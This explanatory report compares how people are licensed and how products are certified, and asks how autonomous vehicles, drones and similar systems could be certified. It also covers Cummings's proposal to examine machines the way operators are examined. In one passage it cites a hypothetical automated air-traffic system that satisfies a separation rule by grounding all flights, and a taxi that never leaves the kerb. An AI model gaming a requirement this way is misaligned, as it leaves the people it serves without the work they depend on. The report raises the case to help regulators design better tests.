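# Certifying autonomous systems that interact with people

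## How people and machines are certified today

Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or a manufacturer, that a product, person or organisation meets a stated standard. Governments require it in trades where a mistake can kill members of the public. An aviation authority, for example, examines an airliner's design before it carries paying passengers, and it also examines the pilots. The procedures for certifying products and people developed separately, and autonomous systems don't fit fully into either. A driverless taxi, a delivery drone or a hospital robot that carries medicines is a manufactured product, but it does a job that a trained person used to do. Regulators have no agreed way of deciding when such a system may enter service.

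An automated system, such as a lift or the circuit that shuts a reactor down when pressure passes a fixed limit, follows clear, repeatable rules on unambiguous sensor data. An autonomous system interprets an unstructured world and makes decisions under uncertainty. The software of a driverless taxi, for example, must classify a shape at the kerb as a rubbish bin or as a child about to step out. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) instead defines a system as autonomous if it can, to a certain extent, operate and decide without supervision. The two definitions usually pick out the same machines, but a driverless metro train that only obeys signals on a fenced track is automated under the first and autonomous under the second. The first is more useful for certification because it separates out systems like the train, for which engineers can write down in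 advance what the system must do in each state of its signals and then check that it does so.

### Licensing a person

A licence certifies an operator, the person who drives, flies, runs or supervises a safety-critical system, and permits them to do that work. Licences for drivers, pilots and reactor operators differ greatly in depth, but they have the same parts. Applicants must meet entry conditions such as age and health, pass tests of knowledge and skill, and practise under supervision. The authority then monitors holders to some extent and can revoke their licences.

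The driver's licence has the least demanding requirements. In the United States, the states issue it, so the details vary. The applicant reads an eye chart, and most states require 20/40 vision, with glasses if needed, which means reading at 20 feet what a person with normal sight reads at 40. The applicant then takes a short test on traffic law and road signs and, after passing, gets a learner's permit, which allows driving only beside a licensed adult. Later, an examiner rides along for a road test on ordinary streets.

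States stretch these steps into a graduated licence for teenagers. California issues a permit from age fifteen and a half. The learner must hold it for six months and log 50 hours of supervised driving, ten of them at night, before taking the road test. For the first year after passing, the new driver may not drive between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., or carry passengers under 20, unless an older licensed driver is in the car. These limits then expire automatically, and most drivers never take another road test. The state then monitors drivers mostly through the police and the courts. Convictions and at-fault crashes add points to a driver's record, and enough points lead to a suspension.

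The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, requires more of private pilots, who may not fly for pay. A beginner needs only a medical examination to become a student pilot, but must pass a written examination set by the instructor before flying solo, according to the FAA's *Are there any tests required to become a student pilot?*. *Aeronautical experience*, a section of the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online text of federal regulations, requires at least 40 hours of flight time for a single-engine aeroplane, including 20 with an instructor and 10 alone. Those hours must include ten take-offs and landings at night, three hours of flying by instruments alone, and a solo journey of 150 nautical miles with landings at three points. Normally, only two and a half of the 40 hours can be completed in a simulator.

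Candidates then take a written test and a practical test, which pilots call the check ride. They may sit the written test from the age of 15, according to the FAA's *Recreational Pilot and Private Pilot Knowledge Tests*, though the eCFR's *Eligibility requirements* set 17 as the minimum age for the certificate in an aeroplane. For the practical test, the candidate brings a logbook, a medical certificate and the written test result. The examiner works from published standards, which the instructor and candidate should review together beforehand, according to the FAA's *Recreational Pilot and Private Pilot Practical Tests*.

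A pilot certificate covers only some aircraft. Under the pilot rules in the eCFR, anyone in command of a large aircraft or a turbojet needs an additional qualification for that type of aircraft, called a type rating. Even a small aeroplane with an engine of more than 200 horsepower requires extra training and an instructor's signature. Pilots must also show regularly that they are still fit to fly. A private pilot under 40 needs a new medical examination every five years, and an airline captain of 40 or more needs one every six months. Private pilots must fly a review with an instructor every 24 calendar months, and may carry passengers only if they have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Airline pilots return to the simulator for checks far more often. The FAA can suspend or revoke any pilot's certificate.

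Reactor operators face the heaviest certification requirements. Anyone who works the controls that directly affect a commercial US reactor's power needs an individual licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, the company that runs the plant must request the examination, certify that it needs the operator, and vouch for the candidate's training and health. The candidate must already have performed at least five significant control manipulations, on the plant or on a simulator that reproduces its control room.

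The NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators* describes an examination made up of 75 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 80%, and an operating test that combines a walk through the plant with a demonstration on the simulator. Senior operators, who direct the others, answer 25 more questions and must score at least 70% on those and 80% overall. The operating test covers emergencies, instruments, cooling systems and the candidate's ability to work in the control-room team. A candidate who fails may apply again after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

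The licence covers specified controls at one plant. It expires after six years, or sooner if the holder leaves the company. To keep it active, an operator must work seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who works fewer must complete 40 hours under a licensed colleague before resuming. Operators also have a medical examination every two years, an operating test every year, and continuous retraining that includes a written examination. The Commission can revoke the licence for a false statement in the application, wilful breach of the rules, involvement with illegal drugs, or any conduct it judges a hazard to safe operation.

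All these examinations test a sample of what a candidate must know and do, and the examiner infers the rest. For reactor operators, the written exam draws a representative selection from 14 subjects and the operating test does the same from 13 kinds of task, both based on a systematic analysis of what operators do. Because the inference also depends on the equipment, regulators set requirements for simulators. A nuclear plant must keep testing its simulator against the behaviour of the real reactor for as long as it uses the simulator, and the FAA approves each flight simulator for the specific manoeuvres for which pilots can receive credit. The NRC may accept an applicant's work record in place of an examination if the applicant has extensive recent experience at a comparable plant and has worked there competently and safely.

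### Certifying a product

Machines are certified differently from people. In type certification, an authority approves a design, and the approval covers every copy built to it. Aviation is the standard example. The maker of a new airliner first agrees with the FAA on which rules the design must meet, and the agency writes special conditions for features the rules don't cover. They then agree on how the maker will show compliance with each rule, whether by analysis, laboratory tests, or trials that include working crews in the cockpit. After several years of gathering this evidence, the maker receives a type certificate. The FAA also approves the factory, issues a certificate for each aircraft that conforms to the design, and can order changes across a fleet when a fault appears in service. The maker must get approval for any significant change to the design.

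American carmakers go through a lighter process called self-certification, in which the maker declares that its car meets the rules and no authority approves it before sale. The federal government writes the standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers. A standard typically prescribes a test and a result. The brake standard, for example, requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. The maker gathers whatever evidence it thinks will support its declaration and attaches a label to the car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, later buys some cars from dealers, tests them, and can force a recall of a model that fails or has a safety defect. In European countries, a national authority type-approves a car before anyone can sell it.

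Type certification can stop a bad design before anyone rides in it, but it takes years of work and requires an authority with enough expertise to follow the maker's evidence. Self-certification is quick and relies on the threat of recalls and lawsuits. It leaves a gap for new technology, because a maker has nothing to declare about a feature that no standard covers and may sell it anyway. Factory and process machinery is often certified by a method between these two, in which an accredited private body checks a safety controller against an international standard and returns later for audits.

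### One requirement, from hazard to test

Both product routes were originally developed around hardware. They came to cover software through requirements-based assurance, in which engineers state what the software must do and then show that it does that and nothing unintended. The example below follows a single requirement through one of the strictest versions, the one used for airliners. The targets are real, but the aircraft and the failure rates of its parts are invented.

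A thrust reverser turns an engine's airflow forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. If one opened in flight, the pilots could lose control. Engineers begin the safety analysis with a functional hazard assessment, which lists how each function could go wrong and how bad the outcome would be. They grade a reverser opening in flight as catastrophic, the worst category. The rules require a catastrophic failure to have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour (10⁻⁹) or less, and no single fault may cause it.

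The engineers then divide the target among the parts. Suppose that the reverser can open in flight only if the electronic controller sends a false command and an independent mechanical lock also fails, and that each of these hardware faults occurs on average once in 100,000 hours. The chance of both in the same one-hour flight is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

which is ten times better than the target. The multiplication is valid only if nothing can disable both parts at once, as a shared power supply might, and if someone finds a broken lock before the next flight. The second condition is easy to underrate. If a lock could stay broken unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, the chance of its being broken on any given flight would average about one in 200. The combined figure would then be 5 × 10⁻⁸, fifty times worse than the target, with exactly the same parts.

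The controller also contains software. Hardware breaks at a rate that engineers can measure, but a software error is a design mistake, present in every copy from the first day, that produces the same wrong output whenever the triggering inputs arrive. Engineers have no accepted way to assign such an error a rate of one in a billion hours, and running one controller for that long would take about 114,000 years. DO-178C, the standard that aircraft makers follow for airborne software, therefore requires a level of rigour instead of a failure rate. Software that could contribute to a catastrophe normally belongs to Level A and must satisfy 71 objectives. Level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, has 26.

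The requirement might read: the controller shall unlock the reverser only when the left landing gear signals ground contact, the right landing gear signals ground contact, and the pilot has pulled the reverse lever. Engineers break this down into detailed requirements and then write the code. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own, which takes four tests for the three conditions here.

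| Left gear on ground | Right gear on ground | Lever pulled | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | unlock |
| no | yes | yes | stay locked |
| yes | no | yes | stay locked |
| yes | yes | no | stay locked |

If a programmer typed "or" between the two landing-gear conditions, the second and third tests would expose the mistake. Further tests feed out-of-range or contradictory readings to the controller.

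Checking code against its requirements gives strong evidence that the code matches them, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are right. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw, and one main landing gear touched down about nine seconds before the other. The aircraft's logic allowed the thrust reversers to deploy only when there was weight on both main landing gears, so they stayed shut during those seconds, as the designers had specified. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

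### Supervisor, passenger, bystander

People encounter automated and autonomous systems in three roles. A supervisor watches the machine and must step in when it cannot handle a situation. Examples are a reactor operator, an airline pilot with the autopilot on, and an employee in a remote centre who takes charge of a stuck robotaxi. A user or passenger benefits from the machine's work and has no duty to control it. A bystander, such as a cyclist in the next lane or a nurse in a hospital corridor, has not agreed to take part and may not notice that a machine is in charge.

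Licensing covers only the supervisor. Product rules and the competence of whoever is at the controls protect passengers and bystanders. For a long time this caused few problems with machines that ran by themselves, because few bystanders came near them. Charisi and colleagues point out that the intelligent machines of the past fifty years, such as industrial robots and automated trains, either worked in a segregated space or could not damage their surroundings. Driverless vehicles share space with the public and can damage their surroundings.

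A person's role can also change during a journey. The car industry grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale from SAE International, an engineering society. AAMVA, the association of state and provincial officials who run licensing and vehicle registration in the United States and Canada, divides the scale between Levels 2 and 3 in its *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems* (2024). Up to Level 2, the equipment assists a driver. From Level 3 upwards, the vehicle has what the industry calls an automated driving system, which counts as autonomous under the definitions used here. It may not need a human driver, but it could still require one to take control. Someone in a Level 3 car is therefore close to being a passenger until the car signals them to take over, and then becomes the human fallback, the person who must step in when the system cannot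 handle the driving. AAMVA notes a lack of standards for what qualifies a vehicle for each level, and recommends that licensing agencies obtain more specific information about what a vehicle can do.

### What the person covers

The licence and the product certificate work together because each relies on the other. The authority certifies the product, or lets the maker do so, then licenses a person and leaves that person to handle what the product cannot do. The brake standard, for example, measures how far a car travels after someone presses the pedal. The driver, whom the state has examined separately, decides when to press it.

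In aviation, the rules define the severity of less-than-catastrophic failures partly by their effect on the crew. A major failure significantly increases the pilots' workload, and a hazardous one can increase it so much that nobody can rely on them to perform their tasks accurately. To grade a failure on this scale, an engineer therefore has to assume something about a trained pilot. Pilot certification can also depend on aircraft certification, since under the eCFR the FAA can use the certification of an aircraft type to decide that its pilots need a type rating.

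Reactor operators train for failures of the machinery that normally helps them. The retraining list in the eCFR requires them to practise handling a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year. At least once every two years, they must also practise handling a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the chain reaction.

The nuclear regulator requires less of operators when a reactor's safety depends less on them. In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). Some of these reactors can meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to deal with an accident. At those plants, "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Orrick,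 says the rules reduce the need for site-specific operator licensing in defined circumstances. To qualify, the maker must show that safety does not depend on anyone making the right decision in an emergency. A driverless taxi has no licensed driver, but its safety still depends on decisions a driver would have made, and the machine must now judge whether a child at the kerb is about to step out.

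## Why neither process fits a machine that replaces the operator

A regulator cannot fully assess a driverless taxi by examining it as if it were a driver or by approving its design as if it were a brake. An examiner who licenses a person tests a few skills and assumes the other abilities that people normally have, but cannot assume that software has them. An authority that approves a design needs to know beforehand what the product must do and how it will behave, and nobody can yet fully specify this for a machine that works on open streets.

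### What a licence presumes

When a machine takes over licensed work, the old licence is an obvious place to look for requirements. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) analysed human licences for this purpose in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, taking most of their examples from flying. They list four qualities that a licence might test: physical capability, knowledge of the job, knowledge of the regulations, and an understanding of which rules matter most, which they call ethical normalisation. For example, if a drone is about to crash and the only empty ground lies inside a no-fly boundary, the remote operator should warn air traffic control and cross the boundary, because staying outside it would bring the drone down among people.

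Even these qualities need different tests in a machine. A written examination works for people because they cannot memorise everything and must reason about the subject. Software could store every answer and still be unable to apply any of them. Fisher and colleagues would run the machine through scenarios it can handle only by applying the knowledge, or prove mathematically that its decisions always respect a given rule. Some human tests have no clear equivalent. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM International, Blanks, Cook and colleagues ask what an airline pilot's eyesight test could mean for a system that does not rely on human sight.

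The larger difficulty is with qualities that nobody tests. According to Fisher and colleagues, we assume that a pilot knows passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, will recognise a bad noise without having heard it before, and wants to live, and so will not crash on purpose. Examiners can leave these qualities untested because almost every adult has them and their absence is usually obvious.

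The equipment is also designed around assumptions of this kind. Designers build a cockpit for a person, so they need not install a sensor for every fault that a person would notice unaided. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a wing coming off. A human pilot will notice, so no rule requires pilots to keep checking that the aircraft has two wings. Software not specifically designed to handle this might detect only the instability, and then select a manoeuvre that needs both wings. Fisher and colleagues also cite a real flight on which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

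A driving test relies on similar assumptions. The table covers a 17-year-old's 20-minute road test and whether software that drove the same route equally well would deserve the same trust.

| What the examiner sees | What the examiner presumes about the 17-year-old | Does it hold for software? |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for pedestrians at a crossing | Would also recognise a person in a wheelchair, in a costume or lying in the road | Not automatically. It depends on the sensors and the training data |
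| Obeys the signs on the route | Would understand a handwritten "road closed" notice or a police officer's wave | Not unless engineers have provided for it |
| Steers, brakes and parks smoothly | Would notice a thump under the wheels or a smell of burning | Only with a suitable sensor and software to interpret it |
| Stays in the correct lane | Knows when to cross the centre line to get round a fallen tree | No. Engineers must decide when the car may break a rule |
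| Leaves a safe gap | Wants to stay alive and does not want to hurt anyone | No. Any such priority has to come from the design |
| Drives calmly and attentively | Will stay awake, sober and calm with friends in the car | Software does better here, since it does not drink, tire or show off |

The last row favours the machine, because Fisher and colleagues accept that an examiner of software can ignore aggression, impulsiveness and a big ego. California doesn't fully trust teenagers on these points, so it restricts new drivers' night driving and passengers. But licensing authorities have long experience of how young drivers go wrong, and can aim their restrictions at those weaknesses. A program, by contrast, may drive better than any teenager for months and then fail at something teenagers find easy.

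The fallen tree raises a further problem, because the law often leaves it to a person to decide when to break a rule. Blanks and colleagues explain that US regulations let the pilot in command depart from the rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires, but the pilot must be able to account for the decision afterwards. The airline itself has no such power. Blanks and colleagues leave open whether a machine could hold it, or whether a person could exercise it in advance by configuring how the machine will respond.

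Fisher and colleagues show how easily regulators could miss something if they tried to solve this problem by writing down everything examiners presume and testing the machine on all of it. If a regulator required only that an automated air traffic control system keep aircraft from coming too close together, the system could comply by grounding every flight. The regulator must therefore also state how much traffic the system has to handle. Similarly, a human driver knows without being told that passengers want to arrive, but a driverless taxi could meet a rule against collisions by never leaving the kerb.

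Fisher and colleagues offer headings for finding unstated requirements, but no way to know when the search is complete. Smith (2022) makes the same point about regulation in general in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, a blog post for the University of York's programme on assuring autonomy. Smith warns that when a decision passes from people to a system, we may not understand everything that our reliance on people involved, technically, legally or ethically.

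### What a design approval requires

If engineers could complete that list, they could treat each item as a product requirement and check it as aircraft makers check the thrust reverser's three on-off signals. By contrast, a requirement that a car shall slow down when a child at the kerb is about to step out depends on two conditions that no sensor reports. The car has to infer from patterns of light and distance that there is a child and that the child is about to step out.

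For this kind of task, developers use a learned component, software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Training adjusts the component's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels on a large number of examples. There is then no line of code that an engineer can trace back to the word "child", and no "and" that a programmer could have mistyped as "or". Measuring how much of the code a test exercised also reveals little, because much the same calculations run for every image. Testers can count how often the component is right on a sample of images, which gives them an error rate for similar images but doesn't guarantee that the component will be right about the next child.

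AI also changes when decisions are made. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, compares two ways to build automatic braking. Conventionally, a designer decides beforehand how the car will respond to each combination of radar reading and speed, and reviewers can check those decisions before the car is sold. An AI system makes them during use, after testing and certification are over. Lohn thinks testing is still simple in principle, though perhaps expensive, when engineers understand the full range of situations the system will encounter, but becomes difficult when they don't.

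According to Fisher and colleagues, a safety analysis built on a list of hazards works if the number of hazards is finite, if engineers can identify them all beforehand, and if the list stays the same for the life of the system. These assumptions are reasonable for a reverser, but none of them holds on a city street. Records of past driving don't solve this problem because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, a model built from a system's logs covers only situations that have already occurred, so a certificate based on it would not cover other possible runs.

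Hospitals face a similar problem. Smith describes the infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's bloodstream. A traditional pump keeps the dose within preset limits. Newer pumps are starting to check whether a requested dose is dangerous, and a learned component could do this by finding patterns in past doses. But a patient may be connected to several pumps and treated by several clinicians, a combination that the training data may not include.

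An autonomous system can be unpredictable in two ways. The US National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) observes that aviation's methods of checking a system depend on getting a predictable output from a given input, so they don't suit a system that keeps learning in service or one that may respond differently to identical inputs. A developer can avoid much of this problem by freezing the software after training and approving each update separately, because a frozen component will normally give the same answer to the same image every time. Freezing doesn't solve the second problem, which is that nobody can say beforehand how the component will respond to an image unlike any it has processed.

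Removing the driver also makes the existing product rules stricter. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the dangerous conditions arise, and how easily a driver could keep control. In the table that Lohn reproduces, a fault that could kill someone in common conditions needs level B assurance if a driver could easily control the car, and level D, the highest, if control would be difficult or impossible. Lohn notes that as automation increases, drivers become less available to help, and some functions move to a higher level.

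A rough calculation shows how demanding such targets are for a learned component. Lohn imagines a classifier that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. The loosest aviation target in his comparison is about one failure in 1,000 hours, so the classifier could make only one mistake in 36 million images, an accuracy of about 99.999997%. Lohn offers these targets only as a guide, since the aviation and military software standards avoid assigning failure rates to software. The calculation also makes the task look harder than it is. A car can check its camera against radar, and one misread image seldom matters if the next, a tenth of a second later, is read correctly. But the next image won't help if the classifier misreads the same unusual object every time.

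Makers can reduce the number of unforeseen situations by limiting the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. A taxi that stays in a few dry, sunny districts will meet fewer surprises than one that must also cope with snow. It will still meet some, because a child can step into the road in any district.

Approving a design may still be possible. The National Research Council recalls that aviation regulators once lacked methods for fly-by-wire controls, which replace mechanical linkages with electronic signals, and for aircraft made of composite materials, but later developed them. In both cases, though, a pilot still did the pilot's job. The Council notes that in the twentieth century, authorities could assess the aircraft and the crew separately because nearly all the intelligence in the system was human. When a machine makes some of the crew's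 decisions, neither assessment alone covers the whole system.

### Software or operator

Lohn asks whether AI is software or an operator. It is built as software, yet it may do work that regulators associate with people. He concludes that software standards suit it better for now. The examinations, hours of experience and fitness checks required of operators were designed for humans, and he finds them hard to apply to a machine. He calls licensing AI as an operator "a promising direction of study" but does not expect it to provide a solution soon.

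His main reason is that human operators differ from one another, while every copy of a program has the same faults. The differences between operators give some protection against the whole fleet failing in the same way, but they also make it too slow and expensive to test every operator in depth. Software lacks that protection, but one thorough investigation covers every copy.

Suppose a city has 10,000 drivers, and 1% of them mishandle any given unusual event, such as a power cut that darkens all the traffic lights. Each event then causes about 100 errors. If 10,000 copies of one program replace the drivers, and that program mishandles 1% of unusual events, then 99 events out of 100 cause no errors and the remaining one causes 10,000. The average is still 100 errors per event, but the errors all happen at once, in every car in the city.

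However, a program can be tested more thoroughly than 10,000 drivers in the same total time. Examining each driver for an hour takes 10,000 hours and shows a little about each person. Spending those hours on the program would amount to more than a year of continuous testing, and the findings would apply to every copy until the maker changed the software.

The contrast is less sharp in practice than in this example. Human drivers can fail together, as when one after another misreads a badly designed junction, and a city with robotaxis from several makers would regain some variety among its drivers. Lohn's argument still shows why a regulator should not give a program the same brief road test as a teenager. An examiner can accept a small sample of one person's driving partly because that person will drive only one car at a time, whereas a mistaken pass for a program could put the same fault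 into thousands of cars.

Lohn's argument is weaker as a case for software standards. Thorough testing protects a fleet only if the tests include the events that would make it fail, and nobody has a full list of those events for open streets. The argument supports testing a machine much more thoroughly than a person, but leaves open whether to test its code or its behavior. Fisher and colleagues would test both, dividing the machine's decisions into layers and checking each layer with a suitable method.

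### How far regulators now agree

Researchers often say there is no consensus on how to certify autonomous systems. In 2014, the National Research Council found "no commonly accepted methods, techniques, or practices" for certifying highly autonomous systems in aviation. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) reported that US manufacturers had no performance standards against which to self-certify autonomous vehicles.

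A year later, little had changed. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on three workshops with participants from universities, industry and government, described certification and regulation for autonomous systems as "at best, in their infancy". Missy Cummings, then at Duke University, who argues for examining machines as operators are examined, helped organise the workshops. The report found that it was unclear even how to write the specifications for such systems. It also found that the systems need assurance of their safety before anyone can deploy them widely, but that nobody can complete that assurance without wide deployment.

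Fisher and colleagues put the number of international standards for the car industry alone at nearly 900. The difficulty was that most of the standards they reviewed, across several industries, contained little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty. One exception was a 2016 British guide to the ethical hazards of robots.

The claim now needs revising for road vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), by the Emirates news agency WAM, a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system throughout the product's life and show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. It must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and keep monitoring it in service. Each vehicle must also record safety data.

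Support for the rules was broad. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP story, describes votes on identical texts under two treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. That agreement lets a maker in one country sell its vehicles in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, adopted the rules under a 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognise each other's approvals. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party behind the rules, told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027, although WAM reported that they would take effect in about a month.

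Guichard said the rules "break that deadlock" after a decade of unfulfilled predictions, in an interview for Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). They specify the kinds of evidence a maker must produce, but they don't supply an agreed examination. Japan's representative explained in March 2026 that the drafts rely less on strict tests with pass marks than on safety management, in-service monitoring and a safety case, according to session reports published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Two authorities could read the same argument and reach different conclusions.

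More detailed standards are still to come. China's industry ministry is writing mandatory national rules for Level 3 and 4 vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* but regards them as the start of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

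The agreement also covers only road vehicles, not delivery drones or hospital robots. In aviation, Blanks and colleagues, writing in 2023 or later, still recommended a careful review of how authorities certify systems, companies and staff. They suggested new consensus standards for functions that only people used to perform. They also judged that traditional training and licensing processes are no longer appropriate where automation takes over part of a pilot's certificated role.

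Even the new road rules depend on a standard that licensing never fully defined. WAM reports that an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. To apply that standard, an authority must decide what a competent driver would do about the handwritten sign, the fallen tree and the child at the kerb, none of which a road test is likely to include. Three months before the UN vote, however, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) suggested in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust in these systems than technical checklists do.

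## Cummings's case for examining machines as operators are examined

Missy Cummings wants authorities to certify an autonomous system by how it performs in an agreed set of tests, much as they license a driver. She flew fighters for the US Navy and now directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre. In Physics Today's *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer* (2026), she recalls that an average of one person a month died during her three years flying the F-18, whose computer moves the control surfaces. She attributes all those deaths to problems between pilots and machines. The deaths led her to take a doctorate in systems engineering.

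Cummings told Martin (2018), in *When Will Autonomous Vehicles be Safe Enough?*, "We don't certify drivers' brains cell by cell." An examiner watches how people drive. She wanted autonomous cars to be tested on outcomes too, with tests flexible enough to still work when engineers change how they write the software.

The comparison with human operators especially suits learned components, because engineers cannot trace their behaviour back to written requirements. A performance test does not require this tracing, and the same test can apply to very different designs.

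Cummings had asked for such tests two years earlier. In *Hands Off*, Cummings (2016) told a US Senate committee that the makers of self-driving cars and drones were using demonstrations in place of rigorous testing. Google had advertised two million miles without an accident, a distance that New York's taxis cover in a day and a half. She wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to lead a programme covering "corner cases", the extreme conditions in which cars will operate. She also wanted makers to disclose how they test and to publish the data, and pointed out that the FAA would never allow automatic landings without verifiable test evidence.

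Cummings used human licensing as her model in a chapter called "Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems", which she drafted at Duke University in 2018 and published in a book dated 2019. She cited the chapter in an article on autonomous weapons (Cummings, 2019) to support her claims that it is unclear whether self-driving cars outperform people across a range of driving scenarios, that the cars' vision systems cannot reliably identify objects, and that several industries need much more work on how to tell before deployment whether a system is likely to outperform a human.

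### Skills, rules, knowledge and expertise

The draft chapter also contained a diagram that ranks four kinds of reasoning, and the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) reproduced an adapted version. The diagram extends a scheme that the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. Rasmussen distinguished skills, rules and knowledge. Cummings added expertise as the top level and showed uncertainty increasing with each level. Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, illustrates the four levels with examples from flying.

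A skill is an action that becomes automatic with practice, such as reading the dials and adjusting the controls to keep an aircraft on its intended path. When a fire light comes on, the pilot first uses skill to steady the aircraft, then follows a rule by looking up the correct procedure in the manual. Pilots need knowledge when no procedure quite fits. In 2009, a US Airways captain lost both engines after take-off from New York, judged that he could not reach an airport, and landed on the Hudson River with no deaths. At the highest level, experts make such judgements quickly and partly by intuition, because they have no time to compare every option.

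Skills are the easiest to automate. A computer can measure the gap between where the aircraft is and where it should be, and calculate a correction many times a second. Rules are also good candidates, since programmers can write them as "if this, then that". For tasks that require more than skills and rules, the computer must first estimate what kind of situation it is in from incomplete information.

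The level of a task therefore depends partly on where the machine performs it. Drones and cars both find routes by following rules. But a drone's map mainly shows preferred routes, tall obstacles and no-fly zones, whereas a car must track every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian and predict where each will be in a few seconds. Cummings concludes that navigation is much harder to automate on the road than in the air.

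Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, explains the difficulty by distinguishing bottom-up from top-down reasoning. Bottom-up reasoning builds a picture of the world from sensory input, and top-down reasoning uses experience and expectation to fill the gaps. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver sees the visible fragments and infers the rest. A vision algorithm that has learned to recognize lane markings by their patterns of edges may fail because the snow has changed the pattern. Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples. Cummings doubts that this can continue indefinitely, since every new sensor and every new condition requires more data.

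Cummings (2018), in *Informing Autonomous System Design*, presents the ladder as a way for people with different technical backgrounds to think about which functions to give a machine and which to leave to a person, not as an exam syllabus. But it clearly implies that an examination must include questions at the highest level of the ladder that the job requires.

An examination is harder to design for a machine than for a person. According to the National Academies, Cummings explained that people who master the basic skills free up attention for rules, and then for knowledge and expertise. So an examiner who sees a teenager steer smoothly and obey the signs has some reason to think that knowledge and expertise are developing too. But engineers can build a car that keeps its lane and reads signs without having either, so examiners would have to test for both directly.

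### One junction at four levels

Cummings applied the ladder to driving in 2021, and most of her examples involve a stop sign. The table places them at one junction. The situations are hers, but the last column adds checks that would follow from them.

| Level | What the car must do | What an examiner would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Stay between the lane lines | That it does so in rain, at dusk and on worn markings |
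| Rule | Detect the stop sign, slow down and stop before it | That it stops at signs of every normal size and angle, and does not stop where there is none |
| Knowledge | Recognise a stop sign that a bush partly covers | That it copes when examiners vary which part is hidden, in arrangements the maker has not seen |
| Expertise | Decide what to do when several signs conflict | That its choice was safe and sensible, since no rule gives the answer |

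An ordinary road test on a dry day would mostly cover the first two rows. The same is true of many of the public demonstrations Cummings criticises, which companies staged in sunshine on well-marked roads.

She gives a real example of what such tests can miss. A driverless shuttle came up behind a tractor-trailer whose driver began to reverse very slowly to gain room. He expected the vehicle behind him to back up too, as another driver would. He didn't know it was driverless, and the shuttle could not reverse. It had no rule for the situation, and the two collided. An examiner who checked only whether the shuttle followed its rules could have passed it.

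Marking the upper levels is also difficult. In Duke Today's *Technological, Regulatory Innovation Needed to Ensure Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Research* (2018), Cummings observed that people cross a double yellow line to give a cyclist plenty of room, while a car that strictly follows the rules stays in its lane. An examiner would need to give credit for crossing when the road ahead is clear but not when a lorry is coming. Two examiners might disagree about the cases in between.

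Expertise may also be impossible to test with a fixed set of questions. If an authority publishes a scenario with conflicting signs, makers will train their software to recognize it as one more pattern. Examiners could keep their scenarios secret and change them often, but they could still test only a sample of the endless possibilities. On the podcast The Deep View, Cummings discussed a man juggling in a San Francisco street, something she was sure no car had in its training data. An authority could add a juggler to next year's examination, but the result would reveal little about how a car would handle other unusual events. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a related objection to driving tests for machines, which is that they take human common sense for granted.

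### A vision test for cars

The ladder assumes that the sensors supply good information. A car cannot reason about a sign it does not detect, so Cummings wanted to start with perception. Six weeks after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, she told Wood and Ainpour (2018), in *The most dangerous stage in self-driving innovation*, that the perception systems of driverless cars were "deeply flawed" and that the cars should have to pass vision tests before using public roads.

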